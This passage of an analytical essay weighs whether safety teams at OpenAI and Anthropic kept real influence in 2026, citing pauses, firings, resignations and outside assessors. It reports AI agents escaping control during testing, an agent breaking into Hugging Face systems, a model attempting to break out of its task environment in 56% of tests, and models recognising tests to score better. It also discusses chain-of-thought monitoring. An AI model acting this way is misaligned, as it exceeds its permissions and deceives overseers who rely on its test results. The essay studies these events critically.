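Legal exposure is harder to assess. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, both after all of these stops. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun investigating before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even without a subpoena, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have seen the legal risk of software that breaks into another company.

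California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, and to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these cases as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change its practices would probably worry the company more. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

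The incidents are the best explanation of the pauses. OpenAI cites them as its reasons, and it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a *New York Times* report that staff had also warned executives about weaknesses in security and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped. If the report is right, some of the necessary arguments had already reached people who could act on them, but the company did far more after the attack. The earlier warnings may still have helped, because staff who had studied the weaknesses would know what to fix first.

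The Astra part of the slowdown better supports the case for building influence in advance. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold into its framework before anyone knew whether Astra would reach it, so staff could cite a rule instead of having to show that a delay would help sales. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. But OpenAI made the decision only weeks after the attack, so nobody can tell whether the rule would have been enough without it.

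A costly stop after such an attack is therefore weaker evidence of a team's influence than one in an ordinary year. Suppose that after an attack, a team with influence would get work stopped with probability 0.9, and a displaced team with probability 0.6, because frightened executives would stop it anyway. An observer who began with even odds should then raise the probability of influence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, compared with 86% in the earlier example of an ordinary year.

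Defenders of the necessity position could point out that OpenAI made a large sacrifice and had people who could tell it what to change. On the displacement view, the pauses were repairs that let the company return to launching models, and it restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the slowdown.

The end of the August pause gives some support to both readings. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It also tested models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack, to see whether they would break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of these tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt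 legitimate work, which a team that cared only about the product would have been reluctant to accept.

The incident of 20 September, however, makes the new controls look less complete. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity its monitors flagged as a likely serious violation, unless they could rule the violation out within 30 minutes. During the incident, an automatic shut-off failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was for a likely serious violation, OpenAI had a rule that gave safety staff real authority but did not follow it in time.

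### A proposal that could slow progress

Safety staff at OpenAI also asked for a restriction on model design that might make future models less capable. Reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. By August, Mikita Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mint's reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article.

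This is one of the few internal requests whose content is public. It concerned people's ability to supervise AI, and customers might well prefer the more capable design. A team whose safety goals had been fully displaced by product goals would rarely make such a request. OpenAI's research leaders have since agreed that keeping models' reasoning visible requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Agreeing takes little sacrifice until the companies give up a design that works better, so it is too early to count the request as granted.

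OpenAI later fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Balesni's belief that they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, though OpenAI had assigned him to work with it.

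The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and the effect on other staff may be the same either way. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, staff could stop making the same requests that a team would drop if its goal had been displaced. An observer who later found few such requests could mistake fear for a change of goal.

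### Computing power and engineers

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, a problem that few customers had yet. The blog post *Someone Else Will* (2026) recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Jan Leike, one of its leaders, resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power.

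Of the four outcomes, this is closest to closure. Leike's complaint about products suggests that he had kept his safety goal, so the team's history is poor evidence of goal displacement within it. Defenders of the necessity position can argue that research with no product benefit was denied computing power even though the company's leaders had publicly promised to support it. Their opponents could reply that only safety work that also helped the product was likely to get computing power, so describing this research in product terms would not have saved it. Both arguments assume that managers judged the team's requests by product criteria, and no public evidence shows whether better wording would have won the team more computing power.

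The promise was also weak. It set no yearly amount, so managers could keep postponing it, and outsiders could not check it. The 20% was also measured against a fixed base, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it would be 2% of the new total. A promise that named an amount for each quarter and assigned someone on the board to confirm delivery would have given the team more to cite.

OpenAI again committed a large amount of computing power to safety in August 2026. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This figure is not comparable to the Superalignment team's, because monitoring covers only some of the company's work. But OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, so staff did not have to secure computing power for each run, an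 advantage the Superalignment team lacked. The company also moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, while many other projects waited. This gave safety work real priority over competing research, although OpenAI adopted the policy just after an embarrassing attack.

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026. The move fits both positions. It appears to favour the necessity position because a company that believes safety helps sell its products could easily explain the sacrifice of taking engineers off new features. But business customers want security, reliability and privacy, so a team that had become quality assurance would also have welcomed the engineers. Stronger evidence would be how many of them tested for failures that customers would not notice, and whether they stayed after the summer's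 incidents were no longer in the news.

### Who safety staff report to

OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face attack. Chief Research Officer Mark Chen told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, now vice-president of research and safety, according to Stan. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke. The company had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

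Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI closed the team at the end of July and called the change "streamlining" ahead of its stock-market listing. The newspaper also reported that chief executive Sam Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI denied the closure and told several outlets that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

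The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job over it. The question is whether anyone still compares the risks across subjects and can argue that a model is too dangerous overall. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, stayed to work on AI that improves itself, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. That subject is one of the least likely to produce anything customers would notice soon, so the change was not simply a move to product work.

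On the necessity view, safety staff who work closely with researchers can affect a model while its developers are still training it. The risk managers at Saxon, one of the banks in the previous section, gained influence partly by getting involved in other people's work. On the displacement view, a leader responsible for both research and safety has to trade one against the other, and her superiors may notice slow research sooner than neglected safety. Research is different from product management, but it produces the models that OpenAI sells.

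The conflict showed in an early decision about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR might get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. A separate head of safety might have made the same choice, since any executive has reason to protect trade secrets.

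The August pause came within weeks of the merger, so the merger did not prevent safety concerns from stopping work. But the pause does not prove that the merger helped. If the structure matters, its effect should become visible later, when no incident is in the news and a safety finding threatens a popular launch.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It made the change in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

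Safety staff who found a model too hard to control could have cited the pledge instead of making a product argument. Under the new policy, they also have to consider how close competitors are, and sales staff and product managers will have views on that. The change supports the displacement position more than any other event at Anthropic in this period, because it replaced a standard based on harm with one that depends partly on competition.

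But the company gave a reason based on harm, and it is not absurd, because a pause by the most careful developer might achieve little if a careless one released a similar model the next month. The team in an earlier example openly moved its engineers from work on deception to work on ordinary mistakes and would have moved them back if the evidence changed. Anthropic's policy could work similarly if the company would restore the commitment once it had a large enough lead. A clear test would be a case where it had such a lead and a model it couldn't control. It would also help if Anthropic stated in advance how large the lead must be, because a company can nearly always describe its lead as small.

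A defender of the necessity position might add that the change protects Anthropic's influence over the rest of the industry. This argument would be stronger if Anthropic could name something it had achieved through that influence and could not have achieved while keeping the pledge.

OpenAI slowed Astra six months later without making the same public promise, so a company that drops its pledge can still pause. But OpenAI had a written threshold and could cite a serious incident. Neither event shows what a company does after dropping its rule when nothing has gone wrong yet.

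### People who resigned

When Leike complained in 2024 about OpenAI's "shiny products", Altman publicly agreed that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike had led the team whose computing power was in dispute, so he was well placed to know how managers had treated its requests, but he was also a party to the disagreement.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that advertising would reward the company for keeping people engaged, and that "the erosion of OpenAI's principles to maximize engagement may already be underway", as quoted by Scripps News. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps's request for comment. HeraldNet reports that she no longer believed the company wanted to support her work on the dangers she feared most.

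Hitzig described a product metric changing a whole company's goals, which is close to what the displacement position predicts for a safety team. But her warning was mostly about the future, and more about how OpenAI would earn money than about how its safety staff argued. The 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' approval, gives some reason to take her warning seriously.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that he had often found it hard to let values "govern our actions", HeraldNet reports. He left the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge, but his remark is too general to link to that decision. It would fit equally well with decoupling or with the gradual change of criteria that comes before displacement, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them.

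In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, David Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He had overseen such reports for 12 models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to the Israeli outlet ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his warning that trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that their scale grows as systems become more capable.

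David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, told a radio interviewer that correcting mistakes after release had worked well for chatbots, according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). As in ordinary quality assurance, customers find a mistake, the company corrects it, and the next version is better. This is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot's rude answer, but it works much less well for agents that can break into a hospital's computers, because the first failure may already be a disaster. Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and airports, where extra layers of protection allow for one person's mistake.

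Robinson's colleagues "work hard, and try to make good choices", he wrote in a passage quoted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, but the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. A supporter of the displacement position would see sincere people applying a product method to a problem it doesn't suit. But Robinson blamed speed and overconfidence. His argument doesn't depend on safety staff having used product language, and they might have faced the same launch dates if they had talked only about harm.

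OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards and that it does not hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary. The August and September pauses support that response, but they do not fully address Robinson's complaint that the company acts only after something has failed. The decision to restrict Astra because of what it might do is better evidence for OpenAI than the pauses that followed accidents.

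According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but left because he found this next to impossible when everything moved so fast. He had spent three and a half years at the company and knew its safety process as well as almost anyone, so his experience counts against the hope that a long-serving employee can gradually turn goodwill into influence.

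All of these people had left, and satisfied staff seldom publish essays about their jobs, so these accounts may overstate how bad things were. But the resignations could also make goal displacement more likely at these companies, because they leave fewer people who remember why the safety work began.

### Outside assessors and harder tests

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI linked the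 programme to a voluntary accord it and other companies had signed at the White House in September.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

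The programme is a concession in one respect, since an assessor may publish something that hurts sales. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocol also has sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But the assessors will mainly study models and safeguards, not the refused or abandoned requests that would help show whether a safety team had changed its goal. Many of those requests would be in internal messages.

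OpenAI has also become more open about the limits of its tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises the company's 3 December account of how it measures alignment. Fixed tests cover only known risks, and models can recognise the tests and adjust their answers to score better. OpenAI therefore also monitors models at work and uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour the fixed tests miss. The company warned that what these agents find depends on their access and resources, and does not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

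A team whose safety goal had been displaced would have good reason to keep reporting tests that every new model passes. In September, OpenAI published such a result for Astra, which had made no attempt to break into the systems around its task. By December, the company was telling readers to be careful with such results. It had its own reasons to be frank, since a lawsuit was in progress and assessors were about to publish. Still, the fixed tests check whether agents evade restrictions, act without permission or hide obstacles from users, and customers would not notice many of those failures. This is modest evidence that somebody at OpenAI still chooses tests by the harm they might reveal.
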